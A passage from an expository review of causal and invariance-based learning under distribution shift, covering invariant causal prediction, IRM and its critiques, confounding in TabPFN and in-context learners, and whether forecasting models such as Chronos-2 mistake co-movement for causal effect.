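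A stable slope is not enough for the procedure to report a feature. If severity had the same distribution at both hospitals, the length of stay would too, and the empty subset would pass the test. The empty subset contains no features, so the procedure would report nothing, even though A still has a slope of 1.0 everywhere. The procedure also reports nothing when there is only one group.

This caution limits how often the method reports features that aren't causes. If each test wrongly rejects a true hypothesis at most 5% of the time, the true set of causes is accepted with a probability of at least 95%, and whenever it is accepted, all the reported features belong to it. In simulations covering 100 settings, Peters and colleagues found that their method's rate of false inclusions stayed at or below about 5%, while every competing method reached 40% or more in some settings. But their method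 recovered the exact set of causes most often in only 23 settings, compared with 54 for one competitor.

They also applied the method to yeast, with unmodified strains as one group and strains each missing a single gene as the other. The activity of one gene, YMR321C, varied more in the modified strains. Given the activity of another gene, YPL273W, the distribution of YMR321C's activity no longer differed significantly between the groups, so YPL273W was a plausible cause of that activity.

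### Invariant risk minimization

Testing every subset soon becomes impractical, since 20 features already have about a million subsets. It also requires a list of meaningful features, and an image offers only pixels. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, proposed a method, known as IRM, that learns the features as well. A network computes a representation Φ of the input, and a predictor w turns the representation into an answer. Training minimizes the total error over the groups,

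Σ_e R^e(w∘Φ),

where R^e is the average error in group e, on the condition that w is the best possible predictor from Φ in every group separately.

This problem is hard to solve directly, so the practical version fixes w at 1 and adds a penalty to the error. Each group's penalty is the squared rate at which its error would change if all predictions were scaled up or down slightly. The penalty is zero only if no rescaling would reduce the error in that group. Suppose a network predicts the length of stay as bB, using only the size of the file, B. The rate of change in each hospital is proportional to b(b − s), where s is the slope of Y on B there. Since s is 0.8 in one hospital and 0.2 in the other, no b other than zero makes the rate zero in both. A prediction of 1.0 × A has no penalty in either hospital.

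IRM requires less of the groups than invariant causal prediction does. The average outcome for a given representation must be the same in every group, but the noise around that average may differ. If stays were less predictable at one hospital, the tests of Peters and colleagues would reject even the true cause, while IRM could still keep it.

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that they coloured red or green. The task was to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9, but they flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so no classifier could exceed 75% accuracy from shape alone. Colour agreed with the label in 80% of cases in one training group and 90% in the other, but in only 10% of the test cases. Ordinary training, which minimizes the average error over the pooled examples, reached 87.4% accuracy on the training groups and 17.1% on the test cases. IRM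 reached 70.8% on the training groups and 66.9% on the test cases. A network given only greyscale images scored 73.0% on the test cases.

### Does IRM beat ordinary training?

Two of IRM's four inventors, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, soon compared ordinary training with eight alternatives, including IRM, on seven image datasets under identical conditions (*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, 2020). Ordinary training matched or beat all eight. Its average accuracy ranged from 63.8% to 68.9% depending on the method used to select the final model, so earlier gains may have come partly from differences in tuning. *ERM++* (2023) reported that ordinary training with still better tuning outperformed the newer methods on the same benchmark.

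In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) theoretically analyzed data in which some features relate to the label identically in every group and others, the unstable features, do not. If the input is a linear mixture of these features, IRM finds the right predictor only when there are more groups than dimensions of unstable features, so ten such dimensions require at least 11 groups. With fewer groups, the best way to predict the label from some combination of the unstable features is the same in every training group, and using that combination lowers the training error.

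For non-linear data, they constructed a predictor that uses only stable features on inputs resembling the training groups, and all features on everything else. In training it uses almost only stable features, so its penalty is close to zero, but in a sufficiently different group it does no better than a predictor trained in the ordinary way. If the unstable correlation reverses there, its accuracy can fall almost to zero. The construction shows that the IRM objective permits such a predictor, but not that training would normally find it. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) showed that the practical, penalty-based version of IRM can fail even on simple variants of Colored MNIST.

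Defenders of IRM reply that the benchmarks mix different problems. Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, found that neither IRM nor ordinary training is clearly better when only the distribution of the inputs changes between groups. When there are confounders, or features that the outcome itself affects, ordinary training stays biased however much data it gets, while IRM comes close to the right answer in the models they analysed. This may explain the results on image benchmarks. As Arjovsky and colleagues noted, people label photographs by looking at them, so the relation between image and label tends to be stable already.

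Two recent papers also tie IRM's success to how the groups differ. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) applies IRM to text classification and states that the method depends on spurious correlations that vary between groups while the relevant relations stay the same. Its training groups therefore differ by design in the strength of the spurious correlation. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) argues that invariance methods do well when the spurious signal is simple and shifts strongly between groups, as colour does, and badly when it is subtle and spread over many dimensions. Even on a version of Colored MNIST, IRM's lead was only 3 points with 500 training examples and 1 point with 2,000.

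A classifier can improve on ordinary training and still be unsafe. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) calculated the worst-case risk on Colored MNIST when colours may be assigned differently. The risk was about 0.95 for ordinary training, 0.90 for a method that minimizes the error of the worst-off group, and 0.65 for IRM. In *Against All Likelihood* (2026), Lopez-Paz, one of IRM's inventors, calls the evidence for IRM's superiority "limited". He attributes this to the difficulty of the optimization and to how little information a single label carries.

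### What group differences leave open

The number of groups matters less than how they differ. Splitting one hospital's records at random can produce many groups, but they all have the same distribution, so comparing them doesn't help show which relations are stable. By contrast, Peters and colleagues prove that in a linear Gaussian system without hidden confounders, two groups can be enough to identify every direct cause of the outcome if all the features are disturbed independently in the second group and the outcome's own mechanism is unchanged.

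A spurious correlate that behaves the same way in every group will pass any of these statistical tests. Suppose that all hospitals follow the same protocol and order medical tests exactly in proportion to severity, so that the number of tests X equals severity Z, and that length of stay is Y = Z + e. If the hospitals differ only in how ill their patients are, the slope of Y on X is 1 in every hospital and the residuals have the same distribution. The empty set of predictors fails because lengths of stay differ between hospitals, so if severity is unrecorded, invariant causal prediction would wrongly identify the number of tests as a cause. Data from a hospital that departed from the protocol would reveal the mistake.

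Hidden confounding within groups can also conceal a real cause. Let Y = X + Z and X = Z + u, so that tests do lengthen the stay, with an effect of 1. If Z has variance 1 everywhere and u has variance 1 at one hospital and 3 at another, the fitted slopes are 1.5 and 1.25. Because the slopes differ, the standard procedure rejects X and finds no cause. Peters and colleagues describe a weaker test, which requires Y − cX to have the same distribution in both groups for some coefficient c, but not to be independent of X. Here only c = 1 works, because it leaves just Z. The test is related to the instrumental-variable method and assumes that the two hospitals' patients are equally ill.

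All of this assumes that the learner knows the groups. In *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2021) infer the groups when nobody has recorded them. They train an ordinary classifier, then split the examples into the two groups between which its predictions are least stable. They then use an invariance method to train a new classifier on those groups. They tested this on Waterbirds, a set of images in which waterbirds mostly appear over water and landbirds over land. One inferred group contained mostly these typical pairings, and the other contained mostly the exceptions. Accuracy on the worst label-feature combination rose by 18% over ordinary training.

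The approach works only if the first classifier relied on the spurious feature. If it had relied on the bird's shape, the inferred groups would differ in how well shape predicts the label, and the second classifier would learn to ignore shape. Inferred groups also lack the guarantee of invariant causal prediction, because Creager and colleagues use the labels to form them. Peters and colleagues allow an analyst to split the data by any variable that the outcome does not affect, such as the date of admission.

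For language models, Lopez-Paz suggests generating the groups on demand. The model would answer a question from several perspectives, such as those of three different medical specialists, and keep only what the answers have in common. He sketches this idea without experiments and notes that perspectives from one model are not independent sources, so comparing them cannot reveal an error found throughout its training data.

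## What do in-context learners do with confounded examples from several sites?

Invariant causal prediction and IRM compare groups explicitly. A tabular in-context learner receives a table and a query and answers in one pass, so any comparison between sites has to happen inside the network or in the choice of rows. TabPFN, a leading model of this kind, is a transformer pretrained on millions of synthetic tables generated from structural causal models, sets of equations that specify how each variable depends on its causes. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) point out in *When to Trust a PFN* that the context and the query always came from the same process, so nothing in pretraining prepared the network for a query from a new site, even though the tables came from causal models.

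### A cause and an artefact in one record

*Entangled by Design* examines this situation with a simulated hospital record that has a causal part C, such as the patient's true health, and an artefact S, such as the calibration of the hospital's equipment. A hidden confounder U, such as the patient's background, influences both S and the outcome Y. In its simplest version, the model for site e is

S = β_S·U + √(1 − β_S²)·ε_S + μ_e and Y = β_C·C + β_Y·U + ε,

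where μ_e is the site's own offset, C, U and ε_S are independent with variance 1, and ε is independent noise. The learner sees C and αS in separate columns, and α sets how large the artefact is in the record. Changing S would not change Y, so S is a spurious correlate.

Within one site, S has variance 1. Its covariance with the outcome is ρ_S = β_Sβ_Y, and that of C is ρ_C = β_C. Because C and S are uncorrelated, ridge regression with penalty λ can solve for each weight separately:

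w_C = ρ_C/(1 + λ) and w_S = αρ_S/(α² + λ).

The weight on S is zero only if ρ_S is zero, regardless of the penalty or the number of examples from the site. This is the omitted-variable formula again, with U as the omitted variable.

To measure how much a learner relies on S, the researchers take a query, replace its S with that of a case from another site, and record how far the prediction moves. They then do the same with C. The causal sensitivity ratio (CSR) is the average absolute movement from swapping S divided by the average absolute movement from swapping C. For ridge regression it equals

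CSR = [α²(1 + λ)/(α² + λ)] × (ρ_S/ρ_C) × κ,

where κ is the average size of a change in S divided by that of a change in C. The swaps in the experiments came from a site whose offset differed by 1.5, which gives κ = 1.516. At α = 1 the bracket equals 1 for any λ, since the penalty shrinks both weights equally. With ρ_S = 0.7 and ρ_C = 0.3, the predicted CSR is therefore (0.7/0.3) × 1.516, or about 3.54. The linear learner scored 3.56.

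The paper treats a CSR above 1 as failure, but a learner with equal weights on C and S would score 1.516, because S varies more between sites. The measure also requires C and S to be in separate columns. If the equipment's offset is added to the patient's reading, as in many real calibration errors, the learner has one weight for the sum. That weight cancels out of the ratio, so the CSR doesn't measure anything about the learner.

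### Linear regression and TabPFN

The data had three columns for C, three for S and four of noise, with three training sites, two test sites and 300 cases per site. The researchers tried all 64 combinations of four values each of α, ρ_S and ρ_C. They used two learners, TabPFN and ridge regression on the context, which they call linear in-context learning.

At α = 1, the CSR correlated with the measured ratio ρ_S/ρ_C at 0.997 for the linear learner and 0.979 for TabPFN. Both learners thus relied more on S when S predicted the outcome better relative to C.

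The formula predicts the size of the CSR less well. The researchers set λ to 0.001, so the bracket is close to 1 unless α is very small. For ρ_S = 0.7 and ρ_C = 0.3, the predicted CSR rises only from 3.2 at α = 0.1 to 3.5 at α = 2, because least squares halves a column's weight when the column's values double. But the linear learner's CSR rose from 1.0 to 6.5 over this range. *Entangled by Design* presents this rise as confirmation because the predicted CSR also increases with α, but the formula accounts for very little of the rise. In a separate robustness test, the setting with the close match (α = 1) scored 4.87 instead of 3.56, so the match between 3.54 and 3.56 is weaker evidence than it looks.

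As the context grew, both learners relied more on the stronger signal relative to the weaker one. When S was stronger (ρ_S = 0.7, ρ_C = 0.3), the linear learner's CSR rose from 2.00 with 16 examples to 3.48 with 512. When C was stronger (ρ_S = 0.3, ρ_C = 0.7), it fell from 1.09 to 0.79. Nearly all of the change came before 128 examples. TabPFN's CSR rose from 3.14 to 4.95 in the first case and fell from 0.86 to 0.60 in the second. The linear learner's change is the convergence to biased weights described earlier, since its estimates are still mostly noise with 16 examples and ten columns.

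TabPFN, the more flexible model, usually relied less on the artefact S than the linear learner did. Its CSR was higher in only 15 of the 64 settings, and the median difference was 0.147 in TabPFN's favour. In most of those 15 settings, S was both a strong predictor and large in the record. At ρ_S = 0.7, ρ_C = 0.3 and α = 1, for example, TabPFN's CSR was 5.78 and the linear learner's was 3.56.

Tests on real tables also gave mixed results. In *Causal Pre-training Under the Fairness Lens*, Liu, Khalil and Goel (2026) added a feature that averaged 1 for positive cases and 0 for negative ones in the context, then changed the average for positive cases to −1 in the test data. On a table of heart patients, TabPFN's accuracy after the change was 0.87, compared with 0.49 for logistic regression. On census data the two were almost equal, at 0.75 and 0.74. On data about law students, TabPFN's accuracy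 fell to 0.21, while a random forest, which averages many decision trees, still scored 0.56. Liu and colleagues attribute TabPFN's drop to extreme imbalance in the law data.

### Even sampling and S-swap

No one can retrain TabPFN for each new table, so *Entangled by Design* proposes two changes to the context. The first is to sample the same number of examples from every site. The second, called S-swap, is to add a copy of every example and replace the copy's S columns with those of a case from another site, keeping everything else, including the outcome, the same. The copies show the learner that S can change while Y stays the same.

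The table gives the results for ρ_S = 0.7, ρ_C = 0.3 and α = 1. "Error" is the root mean squared error on the test sites, and the last column is the correlation between S and Y in the context.

| Context | CSR, linear | Error, linear | CSR, TabPFN | Error, TabPFN | Correlation of S and Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 3.560 | 5.146 | 5.777 | 3.486 | 0.299 |
| Even sampling | 1.272 | 3.449 | 2.170 | 3.176 | 0.286 |
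| S-swap | 0.926 | 3.387 | 0.067 | 3.539 | 0.112 |

S-swap almost eliminated TabPFN's reliance on S but only reduced the linear learner's. The swap breaks the link between S and Y in the copies while the original rows keep it, so a linear fit averages the two halves and retains some weight on S. TabPFN seems to have used the pairing itself. Its average response to a change in S fell from 1.891 to 0.053, and its response to a change in C rose from 0.144 to 1.347, so it did not simply stop responding to its inputs. (The two baseline responses imply a CSR of about 13 instead of 5.8, so they must come from a different run or a different way of averaging.)

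Even sampling needs only site labels, so it works without knowledge of which part of the record is causal. According to the abstract, the same is true of S-swap, but that method also needs a list of the columns to swap, which someone has to supply or estimate.

### One site or several?

Sampling evenly reduced the linear learner's CSR by 64%, although the correlation between S and Y barely changed. The explanation depends on where the baseline context came from, which the paper describes in two different ways. In its data model, the context comes from a single site, but in its description of the remedies, the baseline context is 64 examples drawn at random from all three training sites combined.

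If the baseline drew from a pool of all the sites' examples, sampling evenly across sites should have made almost no difference, because a random draw of 64 examples already contains about 21 from each site, give or take four. That fits the small change in the correlation, but it cannot explain the change in CSR.

The baseline CSRs probably come from other runs. They are identical to three decimals to those in the earlier experiments, where the default context had 300 examples, and the linear learner had scored 3.273 with 64. If those contexts came from one site, pooling alone could explain the drop. With several sites in the context, the variance of S rises from 1 to 1 + V, where V is the variance of the sites' offsets. The covariance of S and Y stays at ρ_S, because the offsets have nothing to do with the outcome. Ignoring the tiny penalty, the weight on S becomes

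w_S = ρ_S/(1 + V).

The offsets had a standard deviation of 1.5, so V averages 1.5 for three sites. The weight then falls from 0.7 to 0.28, and the predicted CSR falls from 3.54 to 1.41, not far from the 1.27 in the table. If this explanation is right, the benefit came from having several sites in the context, and balancing them added little.

Adding groups did not help with the common trend described earlier, because the confounder moved x and y together in every group. Here the offset varies between sites without moving Y, so each additional site provides evidence that S is unreliable.

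### Why did ignoring the artefact not reduce the error?

S-swap cut TabPFN's CSR by 98.8%, but the model's error on the test sites rose slightly, from 3.486 to 3.539. Even sampling left TabPFN much more reliant on S than S-swap did, yet it gave a lower error in all five settings where the researchers compared the two methods. The baseline results also suggest that less reliance on S need not mean lower error, since TabPFN had the higher CSR and the lower error of the two learners.

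The data model suggests a reason. In the paper's equations, the effects of U on S and Y are the same at every site and only the offset changes, although the paper describes the link between S and Y as breaking down at a new hospital. S therefore remains informative about U at a new site, and a learner that ignores S loses that information.

The size of the trade-off follows from the one-column version of the model. At a site whose offset differs by δ from the average in the context, putting weight w on S changes the expected squared error by

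w²(1 + δ²) − 2wρ_S

compared with ignoring S. For ρ_S = 0.7 and δ = 1.5, the single-site weight of 0.7 adds 0.61 to the error. The pooled weight of 0.28 reduces it by 0.14, so moderate reliance on S is better than none. A learner with some unlabelled cases from the new site could do better still. It could subtract their average S, which removes the offset, and keep the full weight of 0.7, for a reduction of 0.49.

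The ranking would change under a different shift. If U no longer influenced S at the new site, any weight on S would add to the error, and S-swap's near-zero reliance on S would be an advantage. The simulation does not include this case, so it provides little evidence about how S-swap would perform when a correlation vanishes or reverses.

### Pancreas cells

The researchers also tried their methods on 16,382 human pancreas cells that laboratories had measured with five sequencing technologies. They treated each technology as a site and used three for training and two for testing. Nobody knows which part of such data is artefact, so they estimated it by reducing the gene measurements to principal components, which are uncorrelated summaries of the data. They labelled five components as S because these varied more between technologies than between cell types.

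The outcome was the activity of the insulin gene plus 0.5 times the component that differed most between technologies. S-swap reduced the CSR from 3.42 to 0.38 but raised the error on the test technologies from 1.74 to 9.12. With even sampling, the CSR barely changed, at 3.40, and the error fell to 1.64. Such a small change in the CSR would be expected if the baseline here did pool all the training sites.

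*Entangled by Design* attributes the large error to the swapped rows, which combine components in ways that no real technology produces. Another reason is probably that the researchers computed the outcome directly from the component they call spurious. Changing that component would change the outcome by definition, so it is a cause in this dataset, and a learner that ignores it should do worse. The experiment shows that S-swap can suppress a learner's use of estimated columns in real measurements, but not that those columns were spurious.

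### Confounding in pretraining

In these experiments, the confounding was in the context. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers with Endogenous In-Context Learning*, studied transformers pretrained on confounded tasks. "Endogenous" is the econometric term for a feature correlated with the unexplained part of the outcome.

The version submitted for review, *Transformers with Endogenous In-Context Learning* (2026), describes the design. Each task is a regression with five features,

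y = w·x + ε and x_j = r_jε + κ_j,

where ε influences both the features and the outcome, κ_j is independent noise, and r_j is the strength of the confounding in feature j. The aim is to predict w·x, the part of the outcome that the features cause. A network that trains on y will instead learn to include whatever x reveals about ε. For least squares with one feature and κ of variance 1, the resulting bias in the slope is rσ²/(1 + r²σ²), where σ² is the variance of ε. This is roughly proportional to r when confounding is weak.

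Wang and colleagues prove a related result for a one-layer transformer with simplified attention. Its bias in each feature has a lower bound proportional to that feature's r_j. The bound also depends on the sum of the strengths over all features, so confounding in opposite directions can cancel out, which does not happen in least squares. In simulations with a five-layer nonlinear network, the prediction error rose from 0.28 to 0.60 as the confounding became four times as strong. The error may have grown less than proportionally because part of it has other causes.

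Their remedy, double debiasing, uses a few examples without confounding and leaves the network's weights alone:

1. Prompt the network with the clean examples and record its predictions for them.
2. Replace each label with the residual, the true label minus the prediction, and prompt again.
3. For a new query, add the predicted residual to the original prediction.

Suppose the true relation is y = x but the network predicts 1.3x. On clean examples with x = 1 and x = 2, the residuals are −0.3 and −0.6. For a query with x = 3, the network first predicts 3.9. Its second prediction, of the residual, should be −0.9, and the two add up to the correct 3.0.

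The same biased network also makes the second prediction, so the correction can fail. If the network adds 0.3 to every slope, it will estimate the residuals' slope of −0.3 as zero and correct nothing. The proof avoids this problem by treating the bias as a shifted starting point for gradient descent. Enough steps would erase that shift, but a network with a few layers can carry out only a few steps. The simulations are consistent with a partial correction. Double debiasing cut the five-layer network's errors by more than half, but the remaining errors still rose from 0.115 to 0.260 as confounding increased. For a one-layer network under the strongest confounding, quadrupling the number of clean examples reduced the corrected error only from 0.178 to 0.167.

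The review version gives the same corrected errors for the three- and five-layer networks at four confounding strengths as it does at four context sizes, so one of the two sets is probably a copying mistake.

Wang and colleagues also tested double debiasing on Yelp restaurant reviews, using a small Llama model that they had fine-tuned to predict a restaurant's popularity on a scale of about 0 to 100. They suspected that local wealth or food preferences affected both the reviews and the popularity. With help from GPT-5, three people selected 60 reviews in which the sentiment seemed unrelated to location. The average error was 23.8 without correction, 22.8 with 15 of these reviews, 19.4 with 30 and 16.7 with 60. Two established methods for hidden confounders had errors of 21.2 and 22.5, so double debiasing needed more than 15 examples to beat them. They did not include a control with 60 ordinary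 reviews, so some of the gain may come from having labelled examples in the prompt.

When no clean examples are available, it may help to use an instrumental variable, which affects the feature, is unrelated to the confounder, and affects the outcome only through the feature. An example is a lottery that decides how many tests a patient gets. Two-stage least squares predicts the feature from the instrument, then regresses the outcome on that prediction, which leaves out the variation due to the confounder. *Transformers Handle Endogeneity in In-Context Linear Regression* (Liang, Balasubramanian and Lai, 2025) shows that a transformer can carry out this procedure in context. The procedure depends on a valid instrument. When Wang and colleagues used instruments with a correlation of just 0.1 with the noise, the error of a three-layer network rose from 0.265 with 10 examples to 0.423 with 50.

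## Do forecasting models read co-movement as cause?

A shop can give a forecasting model its past sales, its past promotions and its planned promotions for the coming weeks, then change the plan and compare the two forecasts. The promotions are a covariate, a series that accompanies the one to be predicted. Several time-series foundation models now accept a covariate's future values as well as its past ones. *Chronos-2* (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, 2026) describes this use of Amazon's model of the same name. In a retail example, the model's sales forecasts rose and fell with the planned promotions and with invented customer numbers, and the researchers conclude that it can serve as "a simulator for strategic planning".

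That conclusion assumes that the difference between two forecasts is the effect of the plan, but the way Chronos-2 learned to use covariates gives little reason to expect this. According to the model's first technical report, *Chronos-2* (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, 2025), all its training on covariates used synthetic data. The developers generated several series, made them depend on one another, and picked some at random as the known covariates. A covariate could therefore cause the target, result from it, or share a cause with it, and training rewarded the model for using any of these relationships if doing so improved the forecast.

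Bai (2026), in *Forecasting Associations, Not Interventions*, tested four forecasting models on data with a known causal effect. A model that forecasts observational data as well as possible returns the average outcome in cases where the covariate happened to take a given value. This equals the average outcome of setting the covariate to that value only if the model also conditions on whatever confounds the covariate and the outcome.

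### The confounding gap

Bai simulates a confounder Z, a control X that a planner could set, and an outcome Y:

Z_t = 0.6Z_{t−1} + noise,

X_t = 0.5X_{t−1} + αZ_{t−1} + noise,

Y_t = 0.5Y_{t−1} + βX_t + γZ_{t−1} + noise.

The noise terms are independent with variance 1. Raising X_t by one unit raises Y_t by β, which is 1 in the main experiments. α and γ set how strongly Z affects X and Y, respectively. In observational contexts α is positive, so X and Y move together partly because of Z. α is zero in randomized contexts, as if X had been assigned at random.

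The model receives 512 periods of context and a future path for X. Bai then raises the whole path by one standard deviation. The model's estimate of the effect is the resulting change in the first forecast value divided by the size of the rise. The confounding gap is the average estimate from observational contexts minus the average from randomized ones. A model that isolates the effect estimates it as 1 in both, so its gap is zero. A model that ignores X also has a gap of zero, so a zero gap shows that a model isolates the effect only if its estimate from randomized contexts is also close to 1.

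Bai either hides the confounder Z from the model, shows it only Z's past values, or also shows it Z's values for the forecast period. These future values stay the same when X changes, because X does not affect Z.

### What least squares would answer

Suppose a forecaster regresses Y_t on Y_{t−1}, X_t and Z_{t−1} by least squares. With enough data, the coefficients are correct. If the future of Z is known, it is the same in the two forecasts, so they differ at the first step by β per unit of X and the gap is zero.

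If only the past of Z is known, the coefficients are still correct, but the forecaster has to guess the future of Z. Bai's reference forecaster guesses it from X, as gX_t, where

g = Cov(Z_{t−1}, X_t)/Var(X_t).

Raising X by one unit raises the guess of Z by g and the forecast by β + γg. In a randomized context g is zero, so the forecast should rise by only β. The extra γg comes from using a planned change in X as evidence about Z. With α = γ = 1, the covariance of X and Z is 2.23 and the variance of X is 5.20, so g is 0.43 and the estimated effect is 1.43 instead of 1.

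If Z is hidden, the forecaster can fit Y_t only on Y_{t−1} and X_t. The omitted-variable formula then gives X_t a slope of β + γπ, where π is the coefficient on X_t in a regression of Z_{t−1} on X_t and Y_{t−1}. The gap between the two kinds of context is γ times the difference in π. In a randomized context π is slightly negative. A high Y_{t−1} may be due to a high X or a high Z, so for a given Y_{t−1}, a higher X makes a high Z less likely.

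These formulas predict a gap for every pair of α and γ, and Bai compares the models' measured gaps with the predictions. A slope of 1 means the gap grows with confounding as fast as it does for least squares. A model that isolates the effect would have a slope of 0.

The reference for the case where only the past of Z is known is lenient. In the equations, the first forecast value of Y depends on Z in the last period of the context, which the model has already seen. A forecaster that used this value of Z would not need to guess, so it would have no gap at the first step, where Bai measures the gap.

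### Four models and the least-squares line

The four models are Chronos-2; TiRex-2, which uses a recurrent network; TabPFN-TS, which applies the tabular model TabPFN to time series; and TimesFM-2.5, which forecasts a single series and handles covariates with a separate linear regression. The last two columns of the table come from another experiment, in which X has no effect on Y (β = 0). They show the effect that each model still estimated from observational contexts.

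| Model | Gap slope, Z hidden | Gap slope, past of Z known | Gap left, future of Z known | False effect, past of Z known | False effect, future of Z known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0% | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| Chronos-2 | 1.64 | 1.78 | 58% | 0.47 | 0.16 |
| TiRex-2 | 1.34 | 1.56 | 107% | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| TabPFN-TS | 1.00 | n/a | 89% | n/a | 0.44 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 1.26 | 1.62 | 88% | 0.72 | 0.31 |

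TabPFN-TS discards covariates without known future values, so two of its cells are empty. With Z hidden, TabPFN-TS matched least squares, and the other three models were more confounded. Adding past values of Z hardly helped. Chronos-2's average gap fell from 0.77 to 0.73, and TiRex-2's stayed at 0.62. But in randomized contexts with Z hidden, Chronos-2, TiRex-2 and TabPFN-TS estimated the effect at 0.84 to 0.95, close to the true value of 1.

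The false effects ranged from 0.44 to 0.72, using the past-only column where it exists. TabPFN-TS had the lowest, 0.44, but this is arguably the worst result because the model had future values of Z, and a least-squares fit that includes them shows no effect. In randomized contexts, every model's average was within 0.01 of zero.

The slopes above 1 are largely due to timing. Y carries half its value over to the next period, so the effect of a lasting rise in X builds up gradually. When the past of Z is known, the least-squares gap grows from 0.33 to 0.65 over the forecast period. The gaps of Chronos-2 and TiRex-2 start at 0.6 to 0.8 and stay near 0.9. Bai attributes this to the models responding like a static regression, which relates Y_t to X_t without using Y_{t−1}. The slope of such a regression has an additional term, 0.5 × Cov(Y_{t−1}, X_t)/Var(X_t), so it includes the accumulated association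 from the start. Measured against this static reference, the slopes of Chronos-2, TiRex-2 and TimesFM-2.5 were between 0.94 and 1.17. TimesFM-2.5's covariate layer is itself a static regression. In a randomized context, a static regression has a slope of 1.33 although the true effect is 1, and TimesFM-2.5 estimated 1.32.

Longer contexts did not remove the gap. From 512 to 2,048 periods, Chronos-2's gap fell only from 0.98 to 0.85 with Z's past known, and from 0.55 to 0.39 with its future known. (These averages leave out the weakest confounding, so they are higher than those above.) Over the same range, the model's response in randomized contexts moved closer to the true size. Omitted-variable bias should produce this pattern.

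### Cannot know or does not use?

When the future of Z is known, the models have enough information to answer correctly, but they fail in three ways. Chronos-2 adjusts only partially, leaving 58% of the gap. TabPFN-TS and TimesFM-2.5 barely adjust. For TimesFM-2.5, the reason is again the static regression. Older values of Z affected both X and Y, and they still influence the present through Y_{t−1}, which the regression omits. TiRex-2 has a different problem, which Bai calls covariate dominance. Given the future of Z, it responds less to X even in randomized contexts. Its estimate there falls from 0.97 to 0.63, and to 0.09 when Z affects Y most strongly.

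A separate test measures how much of the error was avoidable. Bai constructed pairs of simulated systems in which X and Y have the same joint distribution, but the effect of X is 1 in one system and 0.5, 0.25 or 0 in the other. Like the records of the two hospitals described earlier, the paired systems can't be told apart from X and Y alone. With Z hidden, least squares recovered none of the difference between the two effects, and Chronos-2 and TiRex-2 recovered little of it, but no method could have done better. With the future of Z known, least squares recovered 100% of the difference, Chronos-2 75% and TiRex-2 34%, so the two models' shortfall was avoidable.

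In a nonlinear version of the system with Z hidden, Chronos-2 and TiRex-2 were again more confounded than a flexible regression, with slopes of 1.35 and 1.53. Chronos-2 closed most of its gap when it was given Z's future values. On DoTime, a benchmark with 12,150 simulated interventions, both models forecast the level of the outcome more accurately than any other method that was not given the answer. But they got the direction of the effect right in only 68% and 67% of cases, compared with 77% for a regression with no adjustment. Forecast accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether a model gets the effect right.

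Bai also looked for the missing information inside the networks by training linear probes, which are simple predictors, on their internal activations. A probe trained on Chronos-2's activations distinguished randomized from observational contexts with 96% accuracy. Another predicted the true effect, explaining 80% of its variance in randomized contexts and 71% in observational ones. The results for TiRex-2 were similar. Bai concludes that the models represent the effect but do not use it in their forecasts. This may go too far, because a probe learns from the correct answers, which the model never received. A few regression statistics computed from the raw context predicted both the context type and the true effect almost perfectly, so the activations may simply preserve enough of the input for the probe to calculate the answers itself.

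### Randomized series in the context

One of Bai's attempted repairs bears directly on whether in-context learners can use differences between groups. Without changing Chronos-2's weights, Bai added two or eight series from randomized systems to the context of the confounded series. Y responds less to X where X is randomized, so comparing the groups could have given a learner evidence that the association in the confounded series is not stable.

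The examples did not change Chronos-2's estimate for the confounded series, but they raised its estimate for randomized series from 0.75 to about 0.9. They strengthened a response that had been too weak, but did not make the model adjust for confounding. When the past of Z was known, the gap shrank by about 20%, entirely because the estimate for randomized series improved. When the future of Z was known, the gap grew by 5% with two added series and by 20% with eight.

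Bai infers that "in-context learning will not do causal identification on its own". The experiment supports a narrower claim, since it involved one model and at most eight examples. Chronos-2 shares information among all the series in a group through group attention, which ignores their order, so the added examples had no labels to show which X belonged to which Y or that someone had randomized X. A model built to take complete labelled examples might make better use of them.

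In a sense, Chronos-2 was also right not to change its answer. As in the hospital example, the association remains useful for forecasting until someone sets X, and nothing in the input indicated that this would happen. Bai tried adding a marker to indicate it, but the marker had no consistent effect, as expected given that the model had never seen it in training.

### Post-training on randomized series

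Changing the weights worked better. Bai trained Chronos-2 for a few more minutes on 3,000 simulated series in which X was randomized, using the ordinary forecasting objective. In such series X carries no information about Z, so a model that infers Z from X makes worse forecasts. When all the effects in the training series were positive, the model learned a bias toward positive effects and estimated an effect of 0.24 where there was none, even in randomized contexts. Including zero and negative effects fixed this.

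After training on a mixture of series that included only the past of Z and series that also included its future, the gap fell by 76% when the model was given only the past and by 88% when it was also given the future, averaged over three training runs. The improvement extended to stronger confounding than in the training data and to the nonlinear system. But the model got worse at ordinary forecasting. On 200 hourly series from the M4 forecasting competition, its error rose by 47% on average and by 10% for the median series.

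Most of the increase in average forecasting error came from forgetting. The increase fell to 10% when Bai mixed in synthetic series like those used to pretrain the Chronos models, compared with 32% when Bai mixed in real series. The final recipe also trained only a small set of added weights. It reduced the gap by 52% with the past of Z known and by 61% with its future known, while average forecasting error rose by 1.4% and the median by 2.9%. Before the experiments, Bai had set a target of reducing the gap by at least half while increasing error by no more than 5%. The final recipe met this target, but Bai tried many variants before reaching it.

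The lighter recipe mostly turns Chronos-2 into an ordinary regression. With the past of Z known, its estimate from observational contexts fell from 1.72 to 1.46, close to the 1.42 from least squares. Where X has no effect, its estimate was still 0.41. The heavier version reduced this false effect to 0.25. Both versions became worse at telling the matched systems apart, recovering 61% and 48% of the difference instead of 75%. On DoTime, the share of effects with the right direction rose only from 68% to 71%, still below unadjusted regression. An alternative is to pretrain on interventions, as in *Interventional Time Series Priors for Causal Foundation Models* (2026). In one test there, the network correctly predicted almost no effect for a variable that had a correlation of −0.49 with the outcome but no causal path to it.

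### Too little use of covariates

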